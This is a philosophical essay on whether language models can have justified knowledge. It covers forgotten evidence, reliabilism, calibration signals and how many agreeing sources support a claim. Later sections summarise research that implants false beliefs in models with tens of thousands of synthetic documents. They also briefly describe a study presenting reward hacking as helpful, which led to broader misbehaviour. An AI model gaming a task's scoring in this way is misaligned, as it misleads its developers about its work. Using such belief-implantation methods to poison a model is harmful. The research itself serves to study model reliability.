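Knowledge requires justification as well as true belief. If a model had learned Harold Tunks's birthday from a hoax that happened to give the right date, it could state the date consistently and use it to work out his age, but most philosophers would deny that it knew when he was born. The obvious justification for a belief about his birthday is the obituary, which a model working from its weights can neither consult nor name.

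People often cannot name their sources either. Weatherson (2015) writes in *Memory, Belief and Time* that he knows the Chicago White Sox won the World Series in 2005, but he was in Australia, where it wasn't on television, and he doesn't remember learning who won. The problem of forgotten evidence, as philosophers call it, is to explain how such beliefs can still be justified.

### Two readers with the same belief

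Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, gave the best-known example of this problem in *Internalism Exposed* (1999). Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has never come across other evidence for or against it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified and, if true, counts as knowledge.

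Goldman then changes only the source of Sally's belief, which is now the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid famous for sensational stories. As in the original story, she has forgotten the source and believes that she learned most of what she remembers in a proper way. He denies that her belief is justified in this case.

The reader of the *Times* and the reader of the *Enquirer* may have the same thoughts and feelings about broccoli today. If only one of them has a justified belief, justification must depend on something other than their present thoughts and feelings. An internalist could reply that neither belief is justified, but then much of what people remember, such as who won the 2005 World Series, is unjustified too. The internalist could instead count both beliefs as justified, but that treats a belief from a tabloid as generously as one from a good newspaper.

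*Forget and Forgive* (Dogramaci 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Joe, a coffee addict who convinced himself by wishful thinking that coffee is healthy and then forgot how he came to believe it. If Joe's belief is now rational, he has laundered it by forgetting its source. If it is still irrational, he is wrong to keep it even though he has no reason to change his mind. Internalists and externalists appear on both sides of the disagreement about such cases, and Dogramaci notes that many philosophers rely only on a strong intuition.

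We can make Goldman's comparison stricter with language models. Suppose developers train two copies of a model on the same text in the same order. For one copy, the sentence "Harold Tunks was born on 9 March 1931" comes from the obituary, and for the other it comes from a hoax website. If the text doesn't name its source, training makes the same adjustments to both copies, so they end up with identical weights, apart from any hardware noise.

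The two Sallys differed in the past, when one read the *Times* and the other read the *Enquirer*, but the two models never differed. If only one model has a justified belief about Tunks, that can only be because of where the text came from.

### Harman on clutter

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people shouldn't try to keep track of their evidence. Under the foundations theory of belief revision, people must remember their original justification for each belief and give up any belief that has none. Harman preferred the coherence theory, under which they may keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good.

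People can't remember their reasons for most of their beliefs, so the foundations theory would require them to abandon those beliefs. Trying to remember the reasons would also fill their minds with information they don't need. Harman thought that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", because memory and attention are limited.

Recording sources would also take up room in a model's weights. Numbering the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo's training text would take 32 bits (binary digits) per document, while picking out one date from a century takes about 15. A record of which document gave Tunks's birthday would therefore take up about twice as much room as the birthday itself. A complete record for Canberra would need the numbers of a great many documents.

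Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, is wary of this kind of argument, which concludes that one method is rational because the alternative is too hard. The argument does seem to have a gap. If a method is too hard for people, we can't blame them for not following it, but it doesn't follow that the beliefs they are left with are well founded.

Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota attack the principle about trivialities in *In Defense of Clutter* (2022). Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that your neighbour will take an umbrella to work if it does. Someone mentions your neighbour, and you find yourself wondering whether she will take her umbrella. You have no interest in the answer, but surely you may conclude that she will. The paper suggests that a rule against clutter, if there is one, forbids asking pointless questions but not believing the answers. This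 leaves Harman's point about sources mostly intact, since few people would insist that we must remember where we read everything.

Harman's coherence theory also has to deal with people who learn that their evidence was bad. In the debriefing paradigm, psychologists give participants false information, such as made-up test results, and later reveal that they made it up. Many participants still believe what they concluded from it. If Harman's objection to the foundations theory succeeds, this persistence may look rational. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the common judgement that it is irrational, but does not return to the foundations theory. Someone who has been debriefed has a positive reason to think her evidence was bad, and even on the coherence theory that is a reason to stop believing what she concluded from it.

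Harman's defense of beliefs whose evidence is lost depends on the limits of a mind, so it applies more to a model's weights than to the system around them. Developers can keep the training text on ordinary disks, and a public tool already searches all of OLMo's training text in a few seconds.

### Innocent until proven guilty

Harman's view is a form of epistemic conservatism, which holds that believing something gives a person some reason to keep believing it, as long as she has no reason to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes Matthew McGrath's summary that beliefs in memory are "innocent until proven guilty". A conservative can therefore count both Sallys as justified without finding out what either of them read.

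Epistemic conservatism seems to make justification too easy. Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of a book by the epistemic conservative Ted Poston, points out that under this view a person's reason for believing that the cat is on the mat could be that she believes it.

Conservatives also have trouble with beliefs that have no past. Imagine that a demon creates Vic, an exact mental copy of a man called Ric. Vic has never believed anything before, so conservatism gives him no reason to keep the beliefs he starts with. A moment later it does give him one, although nothing in his mind has changed.

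Conservatism has a further drawback for a model. If a model makes up a date for Tunks's birth early in a conversation, then by the next question the date seems to count as a "past belief" that the model is justified in keeping. A conservative can reply that the model never believed the date if it would have given a different one on another attempt. But that reply doesn't help with the model that learned its date from the hoax, since its belief may be steady. Conservatives are concerned with when a believer should change her mind, and they deliberately leave out whether her beliefs came from good sources, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know.

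### Memory as a store of justification

Preservationists do take the past into account. They think that memory keeps a belief's justification along with the belief. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, puts the view roughly like this:

A belief that was justified when formed and has stayed in memory is still justified, unless the believer has some reason to doubt it.

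This gives Goldman the result he wants about both Sallys. The Sally who read the *Times* formed a justified belief and has kept it, while the Sally who read the *Enquirer* never had any justification. Frise describes preservationism as an unchallenged orthodoxy and presents several cases against it.

In one example, a woman named Brown learned something years ago from a textbook called *United States History*. She has forgotten where she learned it, and today she discovers that the book is mostly false. Suppose a second woman learned the same thing from a different book, has also forgotten where, and hears the same news about *United States History*. If Brown loses her justification, the second woman still keeps hers, though neither can see any connection between the news and her belief. But if Brown keeps her justification, her poor memory has protected her belief from evidence that should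 have counted against it.

Models are in Brown's position all the time. Suppose the local newspaper admits that its obituary writer used to make up dates. A model may read the admission in a prompt and have no way to tell that it bears on Tunks's birthday.

Frise also imagines a man, Smith, whose exact mental twin came into existence at noon today. Smith once had good evidence for one of his beliefs but has forgotten that evidence. His twin has the same belief but no past. If only Smith is justified, two people with identical minds differ in what they are justified in believing. If both are justified, preservationism can't explain why the twin is. A similar case is more realistic for a model, because an engineer could use an editing method to insert Tunks's correct birthday directly into its weights, giving it a belief that it never learned from any document.

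Preservationists also need memory to store beliefs more or less unchanged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* explains that psychologists gave up this view during the 20th century. They found that human memory selects from what it takes in, combines it with other information and rebuilds it at the time of recall. If the content changes along the way, it is hard to see how memory could preserve the original belief, let alone its justification. Applying preservationism to models raises a similar question, since every later batch of training text changes the weights that produce an answer.

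### Whether a model ever judged its sources

The larger obstacle is that memory can only preserve a justification that existed at the start. Sally knew that she was reading the *New York Times*, and she might have been more sceptical of a leaflet from a broccoli farm. In pretraining, the software adjusts the weights to make the next token more probable, whether the text is an obituary, a novel or a hoax. Pretraining has no separate step for deciding whether to believe the text. If justification has to begin with the believer weighing evidence, a model seems to have no justification to preserve.

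Some evidence suggests that models can learn more from certain sources than from others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained language models on invented definitions, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Only the definitions with one of the tags agreed with the questions and answers in the training data. In later training, the models made more use of new definitions with that tag.

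This is a little like trusting a newspaper because it has been right before. Real text has comparable cues, such as the layout of an encyclopedia entry or the style of a spam page. But the experiment used small models and artificial tags, so it shows that training can make a model sensitive to sources, not how strong that sensitivity is in ordinary pretraining. It also doesn't show that the models considered whether to believe anything, since a weight adjustment that depends on a tag may be a mechanical process that involves no judgement.

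But we shouldn't require too much judgement. Young children learn many facts from their parents without assessing their parents as sources. Madison's *Internalism v.s. Externalism in the Epistemology of Memory* reports a common objection to internalism, that it sets the intellectual standard so high that it would deny justified beliefs to children and animals. If a four-year-old can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia because her mother told her, explicit assessment can't be necessary.

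Others may also assess a child's sources for her. Parents and schools choose which books she reads, much as developers choose and filter the text that a model trains on. A child whose parents chose well is more likely to end up with true beliefs, even if she doesn't know they did. But this can justify her beliefs only if justification can come from facts outside her perspective. A preservationist who wants to extend the view to models therefore has to accept some form of externalism about how the models' beliefs began.

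### Mr Truetemp

Reliabilists accept that a belief can stay justified after its evidence is lost. In Goldman's version, a belief from memory is justified if it was justified when it was formed and the memory process is conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually gives true beliefs when it starts from true ones. Sally's belief from the *Times* is justified on this account even if she has forgotten where she read it, because she formed it by reading a good newspaper and her memory works well.

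Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) gives the standard test of whether reliability is enough. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's brain that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, and it is. He has never checked these thoughts against a thermometer, and he is only slightly puzzled about why he thinks about the temperature so much.

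Lehrer held that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees. He has correct information but no idea that it is correct. Madison describes Laurence BonJour's similar case of Norman, a clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York. Norman's powers are completely reliable, but he has no evidence that he has them. Internalists say that such beliefs are no better than hunches from the believer's own point of view, and that to be justified, Norman would need to be aware of some reason to think that the President is in New York, such as a news report.

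A strict reliabilist disagrees, because Truetemp isn't right by accident. But many reliabilists say that a reliable belief isn't justified if the believer has an unanswered reason to doubt it. An ordinary adult knows that people can't feel the exact temperature, so Truetemp should be suspicious when precise figures come into his head. Others add that a believer must have at least some evidence.

A language model resembles Truetemp in that other people put its beliefs in place, many of those beliefs are accurate, and it can't say where any particular one came from. But today's assistants can usually say that they learned from a large amount of text, that they are good at capital cities and that they may be wrong about the birthdays of obscure people. A model like this is closer to a Truetemp who has read a leaflet from his surgeon saying that the device is accurate to within a degree. Most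 internalists would agree that he had a reason to believe his thoughts about the temperature, even without knowing how the device arrived at 104 on this occasion.

This removes the simplest internalist objection to a model's knowledge, since the model can have a general reason to trust its answers without having a specific source for each. But it also has to get that reason from somewhere. Dogramaci raises a version of this problem for people. If someone trusts a belief of unknown origin because most of her past beliefs have turned out to be accurate, she is relying on her memory of that record, and her memory is what she is trying to support. He allows that such trust may be justified by default, without any positive reasons.

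The circularity is at least as serious for a model whose description of its own reliability comes from its weights. Much of that description may also come from text about earlier models, which would be like giving Truetemp the leaflet for someone else's implant. Developers could help by putting recent test results in the prompt, though the model would still depend on its weights to understand them.

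### Which process has to be reliable

Even a reliabilist who is untroubled by the Truetemp case has to say which type of process needs to be reliable. A single answer is either right or wrong, so only a type of process can be right 90% of the time, and every act of answering belongs to many types. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman stated it most fully in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998).

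Suppose a model correctly gives Harold Tunks's birthday and has the following record on different kinds of questions (the figures are invented).

| Description of the process | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| This model answers a factual question | 90% |
| This model gives the birthday of an obscure person | 20% |
| This model gives the birthday of an obscure person, and repeated attempts agree | 85% |
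| This model gives Harold Tunks's birthday | 100% |

All four descriptions are true of the same answer. If we describe the process as answering factual questions, the belief looks justified. If we describe it as giving obscure people's birthdays, the belief looks like a poor guess, but adding that the model gives the same date every time makes it look justified again. The narrowest description is useless because any process that covers only one true belief is perfectly reliable, so being justified would amount to being right.

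The Canberra case is much easier. The process behind the belief can be described as "this model answers a factual question" or "this model answers a question about a common fact." Both processes are reliable in a good current model, so a reliabilist can count the belief as justified without choosing between the descriptions. The choice matters for rarer facts, because models do noticeably worse on them, and especially for facts that appear only once in training, where the risk of error is greatest.

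William Alston proposed that the psychological mechanism that produced a belief fixes the relevant type of process, however we describe it. This may be easier to apply to models than to people, because researchers can intervene inside a model and see what changes. A model that says Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa because his first name sounds Ethiopian is using a different mechanism from one that has learned where he died. A reliabilist could then judge the guess by how often guesses from names are correct, and the recollection by how often recollections are correct.

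Someone still has to decide how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same one. But an internal signal that distinguished a model's recollections from its guesses would help, and would also interest internalists.

### The feeling of remembering

The main internalist answer to the problem of forgotten evidence is that people who forget their evidence usually still have the feeling of remembering. Madison is sure that Napoleon was born in Corsica. He can recall almost no evidence for this, but he seems to remember it when it comes to mind, which is different from wishing or imagining it. Some internalists think that this experience justifies the belief, much as seeming to see a cup justifies the belief that there is a cup.

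According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conee and Feldman say people ordinarily have other evidence too. You may have forgotten how you learned Fred's name, but you have reason to think that your memory for names is fairly accurate and that you don't usually form beliefs without good reason.

The feeling occurs only when someone is thinking about the subject, so it can't explain why people's beliefs about Corsica are justified while they are asleep. Conee and Feldman later answered that a disposition to recall something as known is enough to justify a belief. A model would need the same answer, because nothing happens in its weights between one question and the next.

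A bad source can produce the same feeling as a good one. Madison gives the example of someone who believes, because of an Abba song, that Napoleon surrendered at Waterloo. (He lost the battle there but surrendered about four weeks later.) Once she has forgotten the song, she may seem to remember the surrender as a fact. Madison reports that some internalists accept that she is now justified, because she has lost her reason for doubt.

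Dogramaci defends a similar verdict about Joe and his coffee by arguing that people call each other's beliefs irrational to make one another more trustworthy sources of information. Criticising Joe can't serve that purpose once he has lost track of his mistake, so we shouldn't call his belief irrational. This defence works less well for models. Developers who still have the training text can find the hoax, remove it and train again, so criticising a model's belief can do some good even when the model has no record of the mistake.

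The strength of the feeling also seems to matter. Frise compares two men who try to recall the same fact. One recalls it immediately and vividly, the other only dimly, and Frise argues that the second man has less justification for believing it. People's confidence in what they remember depends heavily on how easily it comes to mind. If ease of recall had no bearing on how confident they should be, people would be irrational on a very large scale.

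### Signals of knowing in a model

We can look for a counterpart to this feeling in models without settling whether they are conscious. The counterpart would be an internal signal that is stronger when the model has the relevant information and that affects what the model does.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion weights to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated its chance of answering correctly at 18%. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, the estimate rose to 78%. The estimate therefore moved in the right direction in response to evidence, even though the researchers had not trained the model to make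 estimates for questions with articles attached. Its estimates were less well calibrated on kinds of question missing from that training.

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

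OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that, on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points after pretraining. After the further training that made it an assistant, the gap was 7.4 points, about ten times larger. If confidence serves as a model's feeling of knowing, this later training can make that feeling less reliable.

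These studies measured confidence in answers, but in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look inside Google's Gemma 2 models for signs that a name was familiar. They found some features that were active for films, cities, songs and athletes the model knew about, and others for ones it didn't. When they strengthened an "unknown" feature, the assistant version refused to answer questions about things it knew. Strengthening a "known" feature made it more likely to invent details about things that don't exist. These features evidently affect whether the model answers.

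*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has features that lead it to decline a question by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. It answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. A familiar name can suppress these features even when the requested fact is unfamiliar. When the researchers asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he didn't write.

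The feeling that a name is familiar is a poor substitute for the feeling that one knows a particular fact about the person. People confuse the two when they recognise a face and wrongly assume they will remember the name. This suggests that a model is most at risk of error with someone it has read a great deal about without ever learning when she was born. It may state her birthday confidently, but decline to guess a complete stranger's.

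Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models of 2026, stated confidence is also a good guide to decisions. But their tests didn't measure how well stated confidence tracks facts learned in training, and a model can still get such facts plainly wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

### What a calibrated signal can justify

A signal like this can't show whether a model learned from the obituary or the hoax, because the two models have identical weights and therefore identical confidence. Sally's feeling about broccoli has the same limitation.

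But a calibrated signal is connected to the truth in a way that a mere feeling may not be. If about 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right, then "this model answers with 90% confidence" describes a reliable process. That description is narrower than "this model answers a factual question", but it still covers many answers. The signal is also part of the model's present state, which should satisfy internalists, although strict ones would also require the model to have some reason to think its confidence is well calibrated.

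The generality problem doesn't go away completely, because calibration also depends on which questions we include. Suppose a model gives 100 capital cities and 100 birthdays, all with 80% confidence, and gets every capital but only 60 birthdays right. It is right 160 times out of 200, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is too confident about birthdays and not confident enough about capitals. To find out whether its confidence about Tunks is reliable, we would have to test it on people about as obscure as he is.

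If it passed that test, we could call both the obituary model and the hoax model justified without saying that both know the date. Even a careful reader of good newspapers occasionally believes a made-up story that happens to be true. Her belief can be justified, because her way of forming beliefs usually works, and still be true only by accident. The hoax model would then be like Dharmottara's traveller, who had good reason to expect water and found it only because some happened to lie under a rock. It would have a justified true belief about when Tunks was born without knowing the date.

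## How much support agreement among many sources gives

Whether a claim repeated in thousands of documents has more support than one found in a single good book depends on how the documents came to agree. Many documents state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, whereas only one states Harold Tunks's birthday, but that difference alone does not make a model's belief about Canberra better founded.

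Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a man who isn't sure when his train leaves and checks his memory by picturing a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein thinks the picture can't confirm the memory unless the man has some way to test the picture. He compares relying on an untested picture to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

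If the ink on one copy of a newspaper is smudged, a second copy can show what the editors printed, but not whether they were right. Asking a model the same question ten times has a similar limitation. Ten matching answers suggest that the model isn't just guessing, but it may still have learned the answer from a hoax.

### Copies and independent sources

Bayes' theorem tells us how much a report should change our confidence in a claim:

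odds after = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

Suppose a newspaper gets yes-or-no questions right three times out of four. It is then three times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false (0.75 / 0.25), so its report triples the odds that the claim is true. Even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

If ten newspapers of this quality investigate separately and all report the claim, they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Ten copies of one newspaper multiply the odds by only 3, because the other nine copies would match the first whether the claim was true or false. A book that is right 99 times out of 100 multiplies the odds by 99, so it gives more support than a million copies of the newspaper but less than five independent newspapers would, since they multiply the odds by 243.

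Independent newspapers will still tend to agree, because they are all usually right. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), therefore defines two sources as independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one concluded doesn't change the probability that the other concluded the same. In practice, two sources are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely.

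Real sources often copy some of the time. Suppose that each of the nine later newspapers has a probability c of copying the first without checking, and otherwise investigates for itself. Each one that agrees then multiplies the odds by

(c + (1 − c) × 0.75) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.25)

If c is 0.5, this comes to 0.875 / 0.625 = 1.4, and the ten newspapers together multiply the odds by 3 × 1.4⁹, or about 62.

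| Chance that each later newspaper copied | Ten agreeing newspapers multiply the odds by | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| 50% | 62 | 98.4% |
| 90% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 100% | 3 | 75% |

With a 50% chance of copying, ten newspapers give slightly less support than four independent ones. Knowing which ones copied would help. If we knew that five had copied the first and the other four had investigated for themselves, we could ignore the copies and multiply the odds by 243. Losing track of sources therefore loses useful information, even when every source agrees.

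Agreement among many sources can be strong evidence even if most of them copied. If a thousand newspapers each had a 90% chance of copying, we would still expect about a hundred to have investigated separately, and their agreement would be overwhelming evidence if those investigations were independent.

### Shared evidence and shared methods

Sources can be dependent even if they don't copy each other. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both say that there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Weather forecasts in the example are right 80% of the time, and the friends sometimes get the forecast wrong when they pass it on. Hearing from Alex raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's agreement raises it further, to 82% if she heard a separate forecast but only to 76% if she heard the same one as Alex.

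Even if Jessie heard the same forecast, her agreement adds some support because it makes us surer of what the forecast was, just as the second copy of the smudged newspaper made us surer of what was printed. But no matter how many friends repeated that forecast, the probability of a storm could not exceed 80%.

Barnett gives a stranger example, in which Dawn judges a chicken to be female by its head movements and millions of other people judge it to be male by the way it struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Because the millions all used the same method, they were bound to give the same answer even if they had never met, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Anyone who hears both sides should think the chicken is as likely to be male as female.

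But dependence between sources can sometimes add support. If we don't know whether a thermometer works, several matching readings from it suggest that it isn't just producing noise. Pilditch and colleagues explain that repeated readings from one device can therefore sometimes provide more support than readings from different devices.

### Whether a copier's opinion counts

Many philosophers think that a completely dependent opinion adds no support. Barnett's main example is a student cheating in a logic exam. Anna answered "not p", Beth and Chad answered "p", and all three are equally good at logic. The student would normally go with the majority, but he saw Chad copy from Beth, so he seems to have no reason to prefer "p".

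David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have questioned this view, Lackey in a chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2013) subtitled "Why Numbers Matter". According to Barnett, she distinguishes copiers who use their own judgement from those who don't. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied blindly, Lackey accepts that his answer adds nothing, but she says this is because he formed his belief irrationally, so we don't need a general principle about dependence to explain it.

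Barnett accepts most of what Lackey says about these cases but keeps the principle. In his view, Chad's answer adds nothing if someone who knew Beth's answer could have predicted Chad's with certainty. Suppose instead that Chad has a 50% chance of spotting and correcting a mistake, and never changes a right answer. If Beth is right five times out of six, the odds that her answer is right are 5 to 1 before Chad responds. Chad would always agree with a right answer but only half the time with a wrong one, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1.

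This seems to me to settle most of the dispute, because

 it gives Lackey the result she wants about careful copiers without counting blind ones. It also handles the chicken case, where everyone is rational and nobody copies, which Lackey's distinction does not explain.

Another of Barnett's cases closely resembles that of a language model. Dawn, now taking a logic exam, looks at the answers of Anna, Beth and Chad, who have worked separately, and adopts the most common one. She may well be right more often than any of them, but someone who has already seen their answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a model may be more reliable than most of the documents it was trained on, but it is not an additional independent source for what they report.

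Whether a model resembles a careful copier or a blind one is a separate question. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models reliably pass on information that other people have justified, without any reflective justification of their own. On that view, a model's agreement with its sources would add no support beyond what the sources already give. However, a model that learned more from good sources than from bad ones would partly resemble a careful copier, even if it never reflected.

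### Why training does not discount repetition

Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has spoken to Alex and Jessie, and we hear only from him. How much weight his report deserves depends on whether he allowed for Alex and Jessie having heard the same forecast. The researchers show that their Bayesian method can't determine this from the structure of the network, so someone has to decide how Danny combines reports and enter the figures by hand. A person who asks a language model a question is in a similar position, since she gets one answer from a system that has combined a vast number of documents.

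Pretraining takes no account of copying when it combines sources. Suppose 1,000 documents give the height of a mountain. A surveyor measured it at 2,410 metres, and 100 documents give that figure. The other 900 give 2,140 metres, because they copied an early guidebook that swapped two digits. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups, the model's loss is lowest when it gives the wrong height a probability of 90%.

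Discounting the copies would make the model worse at predicting text, because the next document about the mountain will probably repeat the misprint. Pretraining rewards a model for estimating how often people write a claim, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true.

The model can do better if the text provides clues. If technical surveys give a height of 2,410 and travel blogs give 2,140, it can learn to predict a different height in each kind of text. Later training that rewards correct answers may then make it more likely to give the surveyor's figure.

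Developers commonly remove duplicates from the training text, which deals with the equivalent of several copies of the same newspaper. But they usually look for identical or nearly identical text, so they miss rewritten articles and can't detect that fifty writers all consulted the same guidebook. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies also showed that varied wording makes facts much easier for a model to use, so the reworded copies that survive the filter may be especially effective at teaching the model a mistake.

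Removing duplicates can also destroy evidence. If two reporters attend the same council meeting and write the same short sentence about the vote, deleting one removes an independent confirmation. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) argues a related point, that retrieval systems should not remove duplicates without considering who the sources are.

Their own experiment shows how strongly repetition can affect a model even when it is shown the sources. They gave 13 models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, pairs of tables about invented people, places and things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured the effect of naming a source by comparing the probability of each answer with and without the names. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then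 private individuals and social media users.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against two identical tables from social media users. All 13 models now preferred the social media version, even when both tables came from a single user, which is the mistake Wittgenstein's newspaper buyer makes. The repeated table shifted the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average when it came from one user and 34 when it came from two. When the researchers instead named both users above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still preferred the government table. The models evidently responded to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

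People are also more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Additional training reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79%. These models had to answer without reasoning first, and today's leading models may do better. The tables were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what happens in pretraining.

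### Learning which sources to trust

The best evidence that training itself can favour reliable sources comes from an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023). They trained a model on definitions that gave famous people random aliases, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. After one tag had appeared with correct definitions and the other with wrong ones, the model learned more from new definitions with the first tag. The tag was its only clue to which new definitions were right, because no questions came with them.

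The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with size, so it may be stronger in today's much larger models. But it weakened when each weight update pooled more examples, and pretraining pools thousands, which may reduce it. On one test, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

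The "reliable" source in this experiment was the one that agreed with the rest of the training text. If conspiracy websites support one another, a model might learn to treat them as reliable for the same reason. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

### False facts in forty thousand documents

Later experiments taught models false facts on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true and had another model turn the description into 40,000 news articles, textbook chapters and other documents of about 500 tokens each. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary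 web pages.

For most claims, the model did more than repeat its training text. It used the false temperature when writing software for an oven, and it maintained the claim when another model argued against it for four turns. Telling it that it had just trained on something false made little difference. Longer reasoning also made hardly any difference in a separate test on a Qwen model.

Very implausible claims were more fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use the law in physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Probes could also distinguish most of the implanted claims from true statements, but they failed on the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

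In Bayesian terms, the 40,000 documents were one source, because they all came from the same description. Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out what had persuaded the model:

- Quantity mattered. The false belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.
- Fresh documents often didn't. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on a much smaller set worked about as well as training once on all 40,000. For one very implausible claim, about comments in computer code, cutting the set to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.
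- Variety had little effect on answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the claim in other contexts.
- Credibility hardly mattered. The researchers attributed the claims to well-known experts, to invented people or to nobody, and the model believed them about equally.

A model may learn to discount a source that has often conflicted with other text, yet pay little attention to an impressive name. This could explain why the finding about credibility seems to conflict with the experiment on tags. In that experiment, the model had first seen that one tag went with wrong definitions, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed and nothing in them showed that any of the experts was unreliable.

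In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues trained models on documents that described a claim and also warned that it was false. The models came to believe the claim anyway. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won Olympic gold in the 100 metres. According to an Ars Technica report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026), the beliefs persisted even when the documents came from a debunked conspiracy website. The average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9% when the documents included specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner.

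These results may not apply to ordinary pretraining. The researchers took finished models and trained them intensively on a single subject, and Slocum and colleagues noticed that such models tended to bring the subject up when it was barely relevant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training also leaves recognisable signs in a model's internal activity. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one commenter pointed out that models firmly believe in true events that would have seemed very unlikely beforehand, which suggests that pretraining works differently. Models are also trained on many novels without generally treating the plots as real events.

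Teaching a model a claim may also fail to change how it behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 synthetic documents to present reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as a way to help developers find those flaws. The researchers hoped that a model with this view could learn to reward hack without starting to misbehave more generally, but the documents didn't provide that protection. A fact such as a baking temperature may be easier to teach, though, than a view about a kind of conduct.

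### Popular errors and machine-written text

Popular errors show that many people can repeat a claim without having independent evidence for it. Many have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but almost all of them learned it from other people who, like them, had never been there. The reports of a few astronauts should count for more than all of those claims combined.

A model that trains on this text will also see many articles that correct the myth, and good current models usually know it is false. Errors that nobody has corrected are harder cases. Retrieval doesn't remove the problem, since a search can return ten pages that share one mistake. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small attempt to address this, in which a model judged how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular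 misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

Machine-written text can also spread one mistake across many documents. Suppose a model makes up 4 June 1928 as Harold Tunks's birthday, and five family history websites publish its answer. The training data for the next model trained on the web will contain the right date once, in his obituary, and the wrong one five times. The obituary writer probably spoke to Tunks's family, whereas the five websites have no connection with him.

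Even when a model's answer is right, publishing it adds no new evidence. Counting it as another source is like counting a student's exam answer as a fourth vote when she copied it from three classmates. Agreement between two models has the same weakness if both trained on much of the same text, because their answers may rest on the same evidence.

### When agreement is good evidence

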